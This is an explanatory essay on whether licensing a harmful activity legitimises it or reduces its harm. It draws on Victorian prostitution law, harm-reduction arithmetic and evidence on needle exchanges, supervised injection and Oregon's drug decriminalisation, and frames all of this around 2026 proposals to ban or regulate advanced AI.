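# Whether regulating a harmful activity legitimises it or reduces its harm, and what follows for dangerous AI

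## What regulating, tolerating and banning an activity mean

A government can ban a seriously harmful activity or allow it under rules, and people have argued for more than 150 years over which does more good. Supporters of rules hold that licences, tests or inspections make each instance of the activity less dangerous. Opponents hold that rules make the activity respectable, so that it grows, and shield the people who profit from it. In autumn 2026 Americans were having this argument about artificial intelligence. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban superintelligence, roughly AI that outdoes people at most things, and would pause work on the most advanced systems until a new federal department had written safety rules, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). In November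 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed letting companies continue, with compulsory tests and a government power to block dangerous models. He considers a halt neither practicable nor desirable, according to Mynavi News's *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Rules like Amodei's might make building dangerous AI safer, or they might turn it into an accepted business that nobody can later stop. If they do both, the question is which effect is larger.

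In the AI dispute, a frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. That definition is too vague to enforce, so drafters look for measurable thresholds. Anthropic's proposal of June 2026, which The Decoder described in *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, would bind only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building more capable successors, without any human involvement in its full form.

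Superintelligence is AI that exceeds human ability in most fields, but definitions vary, even between two documents from the same sponsors. The one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. Their press release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers systems that exceed human performance across most domains. Both also cover any system able to disempower humanity. An AI exactly as good as a competent person at most office work would be banned under the summary's definition but might well be allowed under the press release's.

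### The legal positions

A state can take four basic positions towards a harmful activity. A prohibition, or ban, forbids the activity altogether and punishes people who do it. For example, dealing in stolen goods is banned, and no licence or fee makes it lawful.

Decriminalisation removes the criminal penalties without creating a lawful trade. A country that decriminalises cannabis possession, for example, stops treating people who carry a small amount as criminals but still doesn't allow shops to sell it. People also talk of "tolerating" an activity when it is still illegal but the police don't enforce the ban. This protects people less than decriminalisation does, because the police can start enforcing the ban without a new law.

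Regulated permission means that the state allows an activity under certain conditions. For example, cars kill people, but the state lets adults drive if they pass a test, hold a licence and keep to the speed limit.

The remaining position is to have no special rules for the activity. People fall off ladders while clearing their gutters, but nobody needs a permit to climb one. General law still applies, so someone who carelessly drops a hammer on a neighbour may have to pay for the injury.

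*The Case for Prohibiting Vice* (Lehman, 2026), an American essay against legalising addictive products, lists prohibition, medicalisation, regulation and constitutional protection as the controls on such products. Medicalisation is a kind of regulated permission in which a doctor decides who may have the product. Constitutional protection does more than leave a product free of special rules, because it limits legislators' power to make them. Lehman's example is pornography, which the US Supreme Court has given free-speech protection that gambling and drugs do not have.

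Real laws mix these positions. Most countries license the sale of alcohol to adults, ban its sale to children and leave alone what an adult drinks at home. Transform (2023), a British charity that campaigns for the legal regulation of drugs, proposes licensed shops for the less risky drugs, prescriptions for riskier ones, a continued ban on supplying crack cocaine, and no criminal penalty for possessing any drug. The Sanders–Casar bill would permanently ban one class of AI system and, after a pause, allow the class below it with federal approval. So a dispute over whether to ban or regulate an activity is often about which parts of it should get which treatment.

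The effect of regulating an activity also depends on what the law was before. Transform objects to the word "liberalisation" for its scheme because legal regulation brings the drug trade inside the law, where age limits and quality controls become possible. This is a fair description of what happens to the product, but a less complete one of what happens to the seller, who used to face prison and can now apply for a licence. In the United States, the federal process for showing frontier AI models to the government before release is voluntary, as ExecutiveGov noted in *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, and the developers are already lawful businesses. A licence would therefore restrict what an AI company can already do legally, whereas it would allow a cocaine dealer to do something that is now a crime. Anyone who says that licensing legitimises an activity needs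 to say what they are comparing it with. For AI, comparing licensing with a ban may give the opposite answer to comparing it with the present law.

### Three claims in the word "legitimises"

The sentence "regulation legitimises the activity" can express at least three claims, and people who use it often slide from one to another.

Legitimising an activity can mean that the public comes to accept it, because more people think it normal or harmless once the law allows it. Researchers can test this by asking people the same questions before and after a change in the law, or by comparing neighbouring places with different laws, though they have to rule out the possibility that opinion changed first and legislators followed it. They also have to distinguish acceptance from participation. Lehman reports that half of American men now have a sports-betting account, up from almost none seven years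 earlier, and that majorities in polls now favour aggressive regulation of online betting. If both findings are right, an activity can spread very fast after legalisation while the public turns against it.

The same sentence can mean that those who carry on the activity gain legal protection, so that it becomes harder to sue them, prosecute them or shut them down. This too is a claim of fact, and much of it can be tested by reading the statute and following the court cases. The two most important devices are a compliance defence, which protects a company from liability because it followed the rules, and pre-emption, which stops lower governments from making stricter rules than the higher one has made. A law can permit and regulate an activity without including either. Amodei's proposals, as Mynavi News describes them, would leave a company liable for damage caused by its own lack of care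 even if it had obeyed every AI rule, and would in many areas let American states go beyond the federal minimum. A legislature might not keep those clauses under lobbying.

Finally, the sentence can mean that the state endorses the activity. On this view, a government that licenses a wrong declares it acceptable or even takes part in it. This is a moral claim. If a licensing scheme halved the deaths from an activity without changing public opinion or legal liability, someone who believed that the state must never license that activity would still object, and the fall in deaths would give them no reason to stop. Equally, showing that a licence amounts to endorsement does not show that more people will take up the activity.

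How much the moral claim counts depends on what one thinks law is for. Lehman contrasts John Stuart Mill's harm principle, under which the state may coerce people only to prevent harm to others, with legal moralism, under which the law may also enforce a community's judgement of right and wrong. A strict follower of Mill cares about public acceptance and legal protection only to the extent that they lead to more harm, while a legal moralist can treat endorsement as an evil in itself. Lehman thinks the modern habit of arguing only about harm has made these disputes impossible to settle, because each side adds up its own list of harms and value judgements decide what goes on it. He has a point about the totals, but many of the items are matters of fact, such as whether bankruptcies rise after betting becomes legal.

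### The Contagious Diseases Acts

Victorian Britain had this argument over prostitution. The French government had set up a system in 1802 under which the police registered prostitutes and doctors inspected them, and other European states copied it. Parliament passed the first Contagious Diseases Act in 1864, because venereal disease was putting large numbers of soldiers and sailors in hospital. The Act let a magistrate order a woman's medical examination if a doctor or constable swore that he had good cause to believe she was a diseased prostitute, and detain her in hospital if the examination confirmed it. Under the 1866 Act that replaced it, the police in certain garrison towns and ports registered women they held to be prostitutes, doctors examined those women at regular intervals, and the state detained the infected ones in "lock hospitals", which specialised in venereal disease. An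 Act of 1869 extended the system to eighteen districts in all. The Acts did not provide for examining the women's customers.

This was regulated permission, on the condition that prostitutes were free of disease. James Stansfeld, an MP, led the campaign for repeal in Parliament. In a Commons debate of April 1883, recorded in Hansard, he pointed out that the Act of 1866 let the authorities fine a publican for harbouring a diseased prostitute but gave them no power to close a brothel. He quoted with contempt a description of the legislation's aim, which was to make prostitution "if not innocuous, at least less dangerous". A modern writer would call that harm reduction, which means lowering the damage an activity does without requiring people to stop.

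Most defenders of the Acts were respectable people who argued from public health. George Osborne Morgan, a minister who had sat on the select committee that examined the Acts, answered Stansfeld in the same debate. According to Hansard, he cited a memorial of about 1868 in which the presidents of the Royal Colleges of Physicians and of Surgeons, among others, said that the Act of 1866 had made disease rarer and milder in the garrison towns. They added that a comparatively large proportion of the women had been "reclaimed", and that infected adults and children who were innocent suffered as much as the guilty. Osborne Morgan answered the charge of endorsement by noting that the Act required every certified hospital to provide moral and religious instruction, which he thought set the British system apart from the Continental one.

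Josephine Butler, a campaigner for women's education who had taken destitute women into her own house in Liverpool, led the movement against the Acts from 1869. Its members called the system "the State regulation of vice". Butler's *Personal Reminiscences of a Great Crusade* (1910) quotes the writer Harriet Martineau, who argued that inspecting women for the army's benefit meant conceding that vice was, for a soldier, "a necessity to be provided for, like his need of food and clothing". After that concession, the state had no ground for resisting the rest. Butler also quotes the Belgian professor Émile de Laveleye, who told a conference in 1883 that legalised vice did its moral damage by "destroying the aversion which vice should inspire". Martineau objects mainly to the state's endorsement of vice, while Laveleye makes a claim about public acceptance that could in principle be false.

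Stansfeld combined a moral objection to the Acts with a claim about their effects. In 1883 he told the Commons that they offered "a Government sanction" to vice and so raised the demand for it. He argued that inspection gave men a false guarantee, so they visited registered women more often and passed infections to one another through them. Unregistered women, he said, hid their illnesses for fear of detention. In the 1886 debate that settled the matter, Hansard reports him as saying that compulsion gave vice "a sanction, and therefore a stimulus". That the state had sanctioned vice was a moral reading of the Acts, but the claim that men bought more sex as a result was a prediction about behaviour and needed its own evidence.

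The evidence was poor, and both sides knew it. The number of registered women fell from 2,613 in 1866 to 1,796 in 1881, which supporters took for a decline in prostitution and Stansfeld took for a decline in registration. The figures for disease were better. Stansfeld gave the House these rates of hospital admission for the main class of infection among soldiers, per 1,000 men:

| | 1860 | 1867 | 1877 |
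|---|---|---|---|
| Stations under the Acts | 146 | 91 | 35 |
| Other stations | 132 | 101 | 68 |

He argued that the protected stations had improved by as much before the Acts as after them. This is true in absolute terms, since the rate fell by 55 in the earlier period and 56 in the later one. In proportion, however, it fell by 38% and then 62%, compared with 23% and 33% at the other stations. His "before" period also includes time when the Act of 1864 was already operating in some places. On the other side, Osborne Morgan said that the government had picked these stations because disease was so prevalent there, and a rate that starts unusually high will often fall without help. The committee majority, who favoured the Acts, put the total gain at 5.38 men per 1,000 kept fit for duty, and Stansfeld asked whether anyone had expected so little.

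In April 1883 the Commons passed Stansfeld's resolution against compulsory examination. According to Hansard, the government promised a bill to repeal the clauses that required it, and the examinations practically stopped. The suspension was a rough natural experiment. Hansard's record of the 1886 debate includes the results, reported by Henry Campbell-Bannerman, the Secretary of State for War. In the stations that had been under the Acts, hospital admissions rose from an average of about 50 per 1,000 men in the ten years before 1883 to 138 in 1884 and an estimated 142.6 in 1885. Elsewhere they rose from 121 to 184.4. Something other than the suspension was clearly raising disease rates everywhere, but admissions nearly tripled in the stations that had been under the Acts and rose by only about half elsewhere, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that inspection had done nothing. The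 figures also count against Stansfeld's prediction that the Acts bred disease by stimulating vice, at least among soldiers.

Campbell-Bannerman supported repeal anyway. He granted that some benefit to health had been proved, but asked whether it justified the injury to the conscience of a great part of the nation. Sir John Kennaway, who sympathised with the Acts, agreed that many people felt the moral harm outweighed the benefits, with "an appearance of making vice easy for men". Stansfeld also objected on constitutional grounds to the compulsory examination of women, and that objection would have stood even if the Acts had made vice look shameful. Parliament repealed the Acts in 1886. The repeal shows that even when a rule has probably reduced harm, a majority can reject it because of what it does to the people under it and what it seems to approve. It does not show that regulation increases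 the activity it regulates.

Butler's followers called themselves abolitionists, a word they took from the campaign against slavery, in which Butler's father had worked with Thomas Clarkson. They wanted to abolish the state's system of registration and inspection, and its repeal did not make it a crime for a woman to sell sex. Stansfeld described the choice before Parliament as one between compulsion and freedom, and he wanted hospitals that women could enter and leave as they liked. He still wanted the criminal law used against people who trafficked in women, and he credited the campaign with the Criminal Law Amendment Act of 1885. The most determined opponents of regulation in Victorian Britain thus wanted the state to withdraw from prostitution, whereas the sponsors of the superintelligence bill want the state to impose a ban.

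## How to add up harm per act and the number of acts

Stansfeld claimed that inspection under the Contagious Diseases Acts led to more visits to prostitutes. If he was right, and inspection also made each visit safer, the amount of disease depended on both changes.

Robert MacCoun, a psychologist who taught public policy and law at Berkeley, and Peter Reuter, an economist who studies drug markets, wrote down the sum for drugs in a book of 2001. The National Academies' *Principles of Harm Reduction*, a chapter of an American report on tobacco, gives their formula:

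Total harm = harmfulness per use × intensity per user × prevalence of use

Prevalence is the number of people who do the activity, and intensity is how often each of them does it. Suppose 1,000 people each ride a quad bike on the dunes 50 times a year, and one ride in 10,000 ends in a broken bone. That makes 50,000 rides and five broken bones a year. The formula is true by definition, so no evidence could refute it, but evidence is needed to estimate how much a policy would change each factor.

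A government can try to lower any of the three, but MacCoun (2012) points out in *Moral Outrage and Opposition to Harm Reduction* that these efforts may conflict. A crackdown might deter some people from using a drug but make it more dangerous for those who still do. Teaching alcoholics to drink less might discourage them from quitting, and making an activity safer might attract more people to it.

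For choosing between a ban and regulation, it is simpler to multiply the number of people by how often each acts, which gives the number of acts. A drug policy working group, whose report is quoted in Marlatt (2013), *Harm Reduction Come As You Are*, used this shorter form when it multiplied total use by the average harm per unit of use. The short form needs care when the danger of an act depends on how many others the same person has done. *A drink equals how many cigarettes?*, a Canadian comparison of health risks, notes that the harm per drink depends on how much someone drinks in a day, while the harm per cigarette need not depend on how many they smoke. Ten drinks are more dangerous if one person has them all in a day than if ten people have one each, so the average harm per act is higher even though the number of acts is the same.

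### Two break-even rules

Let h be the harm per act and N the number of acts, so that total harm is hN. Suppose that regulation cuts harm per act by a share r but raises the number of acts by a share g. Total harm becomes h(1 − r) × N(1 + g), which is less than hN only if

(1 − r)(1 + g) < 1

Dividing both sides by (1 − r) and then subtracting 1 gives the break-even rule:

g < r / (1 − r)

If regulation makes each act 40% less harmful, total harm falls as long as the number of acts grows by less than about 67% (0.4 / 0.6), and rises if it grows by more.

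| Cut in harm per act | Growth in acts that cancels it out |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11% |
| 25% | 33% |
| 40% | 67% |
| 50% | 100% |
| 80% | 400% |

So the more a rule reduces the harm of each act, the more the number of acts can grow before total harm rises. *Tobacco harm reduction*, a review that recommends smokeless tobacco to smokers who can't quit, gives an extreme example. If smokeless tobacco is 50 to 100 times less hazardous than smoking, it would take 50 to 100 users to do as much harm as one smoker. That number depends entirely on the estimate of the hazard. If smokeless tobacco were only ten times less hazardous, ten users would do as much harm as one smoker.

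A ban works the other way round. Suppose that it cuts the number of acts by a share q but makes each remaining act more harmful by a share m, perhaps because people now do it in secret. By the same algebra, total harm falls only if

m < q / (1 − q)

A ban that halves the number of acts reduces total harm unless the remaining acts become at least twice as harmful. If the ban stops only a fifth of the acts, a 25% rise in the harm of each remaining act cancels the benefit.

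### Comparing a ban with regulation

The break-even rules compare each policy with the starting point, so both policies may pass. Choosing between them requires comparing their total harm. In an invented example, an activity involves 100 acts a year, each doing one unit of harm. A ban would halve the number of acts but make each remaining act 60% more harmful. Regulation would make each act 30% less harmful but increase the number of acts by 10%.

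| | Acts | Harm per act | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 1.0 | 100 |
| Ban | 50 | 1.6 | 80 |
| Regulation, acts up 10% | 110 | 0.7 | 77 |
| Regulation, acts up 15% | 115 | 0.7 | 80.5 |

The ban leaves 0.80 of the original harm and regulation leaves 0.77, so regulation is slightly better. But the ban is better if regulation increases the number of acts by more than about 14%, instead of 10%, or if the ban makes the remaining acts less than 54% more harmful, instead of 60%. Few people could predict either number that accurately before a law passes, so two people could agree about almost everything in this example and still recommend opposite policies.

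The starting point affects how the numbers look. If the activity were already illegal, a reformer who wanted to legalise and regulate it would have to defend more than doubling the number of acts, from 50 to 110, which sounds alarming on its own. But harm per act would fall from 1.6 to 0.7, so total harm would fall from 80 to 77.

### What a ban costs

In *Legalization, Decriminalization, and Other Alternatives to Prohibitions That Create Illegal Markets* (2025), Jonathan Caulkins, who studies illegal markets at Carnegie Mellon University, describes the drawbacks of prohibition, including more harm per act. Illegal gold miners use chemicals such as mercury and damage the environment more per kilogram of gold than regulated firms do. Illegal drugs may contain harmful additives, and the dose varies from packet to packet, which makes overdoses more likely.

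Enforcing the ban causes further harm. Taxpayers pay for arrests, trials and prisons. Offenders lose their liberty and often their job prospects. Suppliers may bribe officials and fight one another over the income, and police who enforce a ban unevenly may lose the public's cooperation. A ban also stops some acts that would have done no harm. Caulkins says most people who try addictive intoxicants suffer no obvious harm, so a ban deprives them of something they would have enjoyed.

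The harm from enforcement isn't proportional to the number of acts, so it is clearer to add it separately. If enforcing the ban in the invented example did harm equal to 5% of the original total, the ban's total would be 0.85 instead of 0.80. The cost of inspectors belongs in the regulation total for the same reason. Caulkins and Reuter (1997), in *Setting Goals for Drug Policy*, recommended that drug policy minimise the combined harm from producing, distributing, using and controlling drugs.

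Caulkins thinks bans can work. The United States bans walk-behind rotary mowers that lack a dead man's switch, and no violent gangs have formed to sell the old kind. He thinks even American alcohol prohibition probably reduced drinking notably. Because results vary so much between markets, he proposes that governments do an "Illegal Market Impact Assessment" before they impose or lift a ban. An analyst would estimate, among other things, whether illegal sellers would step in. Caulkins admits this could slow a government that needs to act before a market becomes established.

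He takes his general lesson from Mark Kleiman, an American scholar of drug policy. Kleiman observed that people who choose between prohibiting and legalising drugs are choosing which type of problem to have, and can't choose to have none. The same is true of the invented activity, where the ban leaves 50 rather dangerous acts, regulation leaves 110 milder ones, and at least three-quarters of the harm remains either way.

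### The "wrong message" objection

People who oppose harm reduction often argue that it "sends the wrong message". If a government gives drug users clean needles, they say, people will think it approves of injecting and more of them will do it. MacCoun examined this claim in *Toward a psychology of harm reduction* (1998). Under the break-even rule, the claim means that g is greater than zero. But clean needles do more harm than good only if g exceeds r / (1 − r), so an opponent who is arguing about harm has to say how much injecting would increase.

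The number of acts can also grow without any message of approval. According to the National Academies chapter, when people think an activity has become safer, more of them may start, fewer may stop, and some who stopped may return. Those who already do it may do it more often or less carefully. Taking more risk because a safeguard has reduced it is called risk compensation. In 1998 MacCoun judged that such responses were usually slight and offset only part of the gain in safety. The chapter classifies compulsory seat belts as conveying no approval of unsafe driving, though drivers go faster with them. It classifies needle exchange as conveying approval of injecting, though the exchanges do not increase the number of people who inject. The committee called these entries crude summaries, but they are still a reason not to treat approval and growth as the same thing.

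MacCoun also wanted to know why some people oppose harm reduction even when it works. He suggested asking an opponent of needle exchange up to three questions:

1. Would you still be opposed if it reduced total harm?
2. If so, would you still be opposed if it reduced harm without any increase in drug use?
3. If so, would you be opposed to drug use even if it were completely harmless?

Someone who first answers no at question 1 accepts the arithmetic and only needs better evidence. Someone who first answers no at question 2 objects to the increase in drug use itself. Some people would answer yes to all three, and no reduction in harm could meet their objection. MacCoun and Reuter imagined a drug called Rhapsodol, which gives half an hour of pleasant visions and love for all living creatures, has no after-effects and works only if the user sits or lies still. Most of MacCoun's student audiences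 had no objection to it, but there were always some people, even in Berkeley, who thought it immoral or wanted to ban it.

MacCoun surveyed 1,050 Californian adults by telephone in 2004 to find out why people react this way. He asked each person about one risky behaviour, chosen at random from four. The table shows the share who favoured each approach.

| | Try to stop people doing it | Make it less dangerous |
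|---|---|---|
| Heroin use | 85% | 50% |
| Smoking | 72% | 65% |
| Teenage sex | 53% | 64% |
| Skateboarding | 23% | 86% |

Many people favoured both stopping a behaviour and making it safer. In a second survey, MacCoun asked 993 Californians whether various adjectives described a behaviour. People were more likely to prefer stopping it to making it safer if they called it immoral, disgusting, irresponsible or dangerous, and "disgusting" was the best single predictor. Calling it harmless, common or nobody else's business made no difference once he allowed for the other answers.

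Liberals can react the same way. MacCoun asked 58 public-policy students at Berkeley, most of them liberal, about either needle exchange or an Italian doctor's proposal to replace female genital cutting with a symbolic pinprick. The students preferred providing clean needles to trying to stop heroin use, but they preferred trying to stop genital cutting to offering the pinprick. Moral outrage statistically accounted for much of the difference, while their ratings of harm did not help explain it. MacCoun concluded that people are willing to "keep some behaviors harmful" if they think those behaviours are wrong.

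His evidence supports a weaker version of that conclusion. He counted "dangerous" as one of four adjectives expressing moral outrage, although it is also an ordinary judgement about harm. In the 2004 survey, people who thought heroin use more harmful to the user were more likely to prefer stopping it. Opponents of harm reduction probably have mixed reasons, and some of them would change their minds if the facts changed. In *Scientific American*, researchers who surveyed more than 1,000 Americans report that when people object to an activity because it is harmful, making it safer can make it more morally acceptable to them. This could help win support for needle exchange, but it also worries opponents, because people who find an activity more acceptable may be more willing to take it up.

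### Where the arithmetic needs care

The formula can mislead if you change one factor and assume the others stay the same. Suppose an activity consists of 100 acts, 80 by casual users that do one unit of harm each and 20 by heavy users that do 16 units each. Total harm is 400. If a ban stops 50 of the casual acts and none of the heavy ones, it halves the number of acts but leaves 350 units of harm. The average harm per act rises from 4 to 7, though no single act has become more dangerous. Caulkins and Reuter found a similar pattern in American cocaine figures, where emergency-room cases rose dramatically while the number of people who reported using the drug fell. They explain that emergencies come from a small group of more serious users, which can grow while casual use declines. The average is even less useful when a single act could cause a catastrophe.

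Adding up harm also requires a common unit. Caulkins and Reuter say that no unit covers both battered children and burglaries. MacCoun's version of the formula adds different types of harm, such as damage to health and to public safety, but somebody has to decide how much each type counts. *Toward an Improved Multi-Criteria Drug Harm Assessment Process and Evidence-Based Drug Policies* describes how a British committee founded by the scientist David Nutt dealt with this. Experts scored each drug from 0 to 100 on 16 kinds of harm and then gave each kind a weight. The weights are value judgements, so experts who agree on every fact can still rank the drugs differently.

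A mistake may also be hard to undo. Methadone, a substitute that doctors give to heroin addicts, might have led more people to start on heroin, and the National Academies committee thought this would have been hard to predict or reverse. It suggested holding harm-reduction measures to a higher standard of proof and introducing them one step at a time. A policy that looks slightly better on the best estimate may therefore be the wrong choice if its failures would last longer.

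Finally, a total doesn't show who suffers the harm. If 60 of the original 100 units of harm fell on participants and 40 on bystanders, regulation that halved the danger to participants and did nothing for bystanders would cut the average harm per act by 30%. With 10% more acts, harm to participants would fall from 60 to 33, but harm to bystanders would rise from 40 to 44. If the ban reduced harm to both groups by the same proportion, harm to bystanders would fall to 32. Someone who counts everybody's harm equally should choose regulation, because its total is 77 against the ban's 80, but someone who thinks that adults may risk only their own health should choose the ban.

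## What happened when drugs, betting and sex work were made safer or legal

This arithmetic requires estimates of how much a policy changes the harm per act and the number of acts. The best estimates come from comparing places that changed a law or opened a service with similar places that did not. If overdose deaths rise by 10 per 100,000 people in a county that opens a clinic and by 7 in similar counties that don't, the clinic's estimated effect is 3 extra deaths per 100,000. Economists call this method difference-in-differences, and it works only if deaths would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the clinic. A related method, the synthetic control, compares a place with a weighted mix of other places, chosen so that the mix followed the same path as that place before the change.

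Most of these studies count deaths, infections or bankruptcies, which measure total harm. Most researchers can't observe how often people inject drugs or pay for sex, so they usually have to infer it from other data.

### Clean needles and risk compensation

A syringe exchange gives clean needles to people who inject drugs and collects their used ones. The drugs stay illegal. The exchange is meant to stop people sharing needles, which spreads HIV.

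Opponents of providing clean needles worry that someone who no longer fears catching HIV from a needle might inject more often, an effect called risk compensation. A clean needle would make each injection safer, but it wouldn't prevent an overdose, and every extra injection would carry that risk.

Packham (2022), in *Syringe Exchange Programs and Harm Reduction*, looked for this in American data. She found 79 counties where an exchange opened between 2009 and 2016 and compared them with counties that had none. Her preferred estimates, in cases per 100,000 people a year, allow for anything that affected a whole state in a given year:

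| | All counties | Urban | Rural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in HIV diagnoses | −0.96 | −1.15 | −0.31 |
| Change in opioid deaths | +2.12 | +1.40 | +2.51 |

Across all counties, HIV diagnoses fell by 15% and deaths from opioids such as heroin rose by 22%. In other versions of her model, HIV diagnoses fell by as much as 18.2%. The separate urban and rural figures are less certain, and the rise in urban deaths and the fall in rural HIV could both be due to chance. If the overall estimates are right, the average exchange was associated with one fewer HIV diagnosis and two more deaths.

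Packham tested the result on deaths by running 105 versions of the analysis with different samples, comparison groups and methods. All 105 estimated an increase in deaths, and 76 of the estimates were statistically significant at the 5% level. Deaths in the two groups of counties had also followed similar trends before the exchanges opened.

She could not observe drug use directly. As evidence that it increased, she reports that opioid-related emergency visits rose in states after exchanges opened, and that arrests for possessing opioids rose by 13% to 28%. She suggests that free supplies make injecting cheaper, that users meet others who know where to buy stronger drugs, and that an exchange may lead them to expect leniency from the police. None of these is risk compensation in the strict sense, because all of them could increase drug use even if nobody felt safer. Her study therefore tests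 whether exchanges lead to more deaths, but it can't show that a feeling of safety is the cause.

Stacey McKenna, who reviewed the paper for the R Street Institute, an American think tank, thinks fentanyl may explain the result. Fentanyl, a synthetic opioid up to 50 times as potent as heroin, reached different towns at different times. If local health workers opened an exchange because they expected fentanyl to arrive, deaths would rise after the opening even if the exchange saved lives. Packham's check on earlier trends would not detect this, because deaths would not have risen before the exchange opened. Her allowance for state-wide changes would not correct for it if fentanyl reached one county before its neighbours.

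McKenna also points out that some exchanges had probably operated unofficially before their recorded opening dates, and that Packham did not know which exchanges handed out naloxone, a medicine that reverses opioid overdoses. She also says that leaving out exchanges that opened and then closed could bias the sample towards places with severe problems, but this objection is weaker because Packham found only two closures.

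The timing of the deaths fits both explanations. The effect on deaths came mainly from exchanges that opened between 2013 and 2016, after fentanyl had arrived in the United States. Needles were just as clean in 2010, so if safer needles encouraged more injecting, the earlier exchanges should have encouraged it too. But extra injections would have killed fewer people when the drug was heroin, and any increase in injecting might not have shown up in the death figures.

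Earlier studies of syringe exchanges generally found no increase in drug use. Packham objects that they relied on small samples and users' own reports. McKenna cites research in which people who used exchanges were four to five times as likely as other drug users to enter and maintain long-term recovery, but they may already have been more concerned about their health. In Packham's records from one exchange in Portsmouth, Ohio, only 1% of clients accepted a referral to treatment.

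In 2026 researchers modelled cuts of between 11% and 80% in federal funding for exchanges. They projected up to 15,600 additional overdose deaths over five years, as Pieters (2026) reports in *New Study Projects Thousands of Preventable Deaths*. This projection can't settle the argument with Packham, because the researchers had to assume how exchanges affect overdoses, which is the point in dispute.

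The evidence that needle exchanges reduce HIV is good, but the evidence on overdose deaths is worrying and unsettled. The risk of infection per injection fell. The risk of overdose per injection may have risen, but if so, it rose because of what dealers were selling. The number of injections may also have increased, though nobody in this dispute has counted them.

### Supervised injection

At a supervised injection site, people bring their own drugs and inject them while staff watch for overdoses. Vancouver opened North America's first official site in September 2003. *Reduction in overdose mortality* (Marshall, Milloy and colleagues, 2011) used coroners' records to compare deaths within 500 metres of the site with deaths in the rest of the city.

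| Overdose deaths per 100,000 people a year | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 500 metres | 253.8 | 165.1 | −35.0% |
| Rest of Vancouver | 7.6 | 6.9 | −9.3% |

The rate near the site fell much further, but it is based on small numbers: 56 deaths in the nearly 33 months before the site opened and 33 in the just over 27 months afterwards. The margin of error on the 35% fall runs from no change to a fall of 58%. Marshall and colleagues checked whether more people near the site had started methadone treatment, which could also have reduced deaths. They found that when the study of site users began, enrolment was similar among those who lived nearby and those who lived elsewhere.

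The 35% fall is also surprisingly large for such a small site. The site had 12 seats and supervised about 500 injections a day in a neighbourhood with about 5,000 people who injected drugs, according to the study, as quoted in Drug Policy Facts' *Supervised Consumption Sites and Overdose Mortality*. That was about 5% of the neighbourhood's injections. Making those injections safe should prevent about 5% of deaths, unless they were unusually dangerous. The site did attract people at higher risk of overdose and refer them to other services, but luck or some other cause probably still explains part of the fall.

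*Supervised consumption sites and population-level overdose mortality* (Gariépy, Prowse and colleagues, 2025) reviewed six newer studies, all from Canada. Only two had a proper comparison group. One compared areas of British Columbia that opened sites with similar areas that did not, and the other compared Ontario's health districts with synthetic controls. Neither found a significant province-wide effect on deaths, though the Ontario study found lower death rates in the London and Thunder Bay districts.

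The studies without comparison groups gave more encouraging results in some cities. Edmonton had about six fewer deaths a month after its sites opened, while Lethbridge had no change. In Toronto, overdose deaths fell by 67% within 500 metres of a site and by 24% further away, although the second figure could be due to chance. In a 2026 correction, Gariépy and colleagues added that the Toronto researchers had allowed for differences between neighbourhoods and had found that the link between living near a site and lower mortality grew stronger from 2018 to 2019.

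*Using health service data to understand unregulated toxic drug deaths in Alberta* reports that drug deaths tended to be lower when visits to sites were higher between 2018 and 2023. This is weak evidence that the sites prevented deaths, because pandemic lockdowns could have contributed to both fewer visits and more deaths. Gariépy and colleagues note that visits in Alberta fell by 64% in the pandemic's early months while fentanyl deaths rose by 118%.

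Supervised consumption sites clearly make individual injections safer. Canadian sites responded to more than 60,000 overdoses between 2017 and 2024 and reported no deaths on the premises. OnPoint NYC (2025), which runs New York's two sites, says its staff intervened in 1,983 overdoses in four years. It describes this as nearly 2,000 lives saved, but that estimate is too high because many people survive an overdose without help.

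But in Ontario the sites cover less than 1% of the occasions when people take potentially lethal drugs. Even if drug use at the sites were perfectly safe, deaths would fall by only about 1%, which no province-wide study could detect. The failure to find a province-wide effect is therefore weak evidence about whether the sites work for the people who use them.

Alberta closed the supervised drug consumption site in Red Deer in March 2025, and researchers followed 381 people who had used it, alongside 300 who used the site in Lethbridge. CATIE, a Canadian health-information organisation, reports that hospital admissions rose among the Red Deer group after the closure, while deaths and ambulance calls for overdoses did not change significantly. The study was too small to show that the closure was safe, because ambulance calls would have had to change by about 96% for the researchers to reliably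 detect a difference.

Supervised injection sites test risk compensation more strongly than needle exchanges do, because they protect people from the overdose itself. If safety led users to inject much more, the increase should appear at these sites. Drug Policy Facts quotes Marshall and colleagues as saying that earlier studies had not linked the sites with more injecting. In *Impact of harm minimization interventions on reducing blood-borne infection transmission*, an overview of earlier reviews, about 85% of the studies of supervised sites reported less unsafe injecting, though the evidence was too limited for a firm conclusion. People who use these sites still have to find and pay for their drugs, which may be why safety alone has little effect on how often they inject.

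### Oregon decriminalises drugs and changes its mind

In November 2020 Oregon voters approved Measure 110, which decriminalised possession of small amounts of any drug. From February 2021, people caught with heroin or fentanyl faced a $100 fine, which Scientific American compared to a parking ticket. Selling drugs remained a crime. The measure also redirected hundreds of millions of dollars in cannabis revenue, partly to treatment, but treatment capacity did not grow enough to meet the state's needs.

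Overdose deaths in Oregon then rose by 41% within a year, compared with 13% nationally. By April 2023, 63% of voters wanted criminal penalties back, according to a poll reported by OPB (2023), the state's public broadcaster. In 2024 the state made drug possession a misdemeanour again, with up to six months in jail (Brown University, 2024).

Researchers still disagree about how many of the deaths Measure 110 caused. *Does decriminalization cause more drug overdose deaths* (Spencer, 2022) compared Oregon with a synthetic control and attributed 181 extra deaths in 2021 to the measure, an increase of 23%. Joshi and colleagues (2023) used a similar method, with a comparison built from 13 states that had similar overdose rates, and found no significant difference in deaths (reported in Medical Xpress, 2023).

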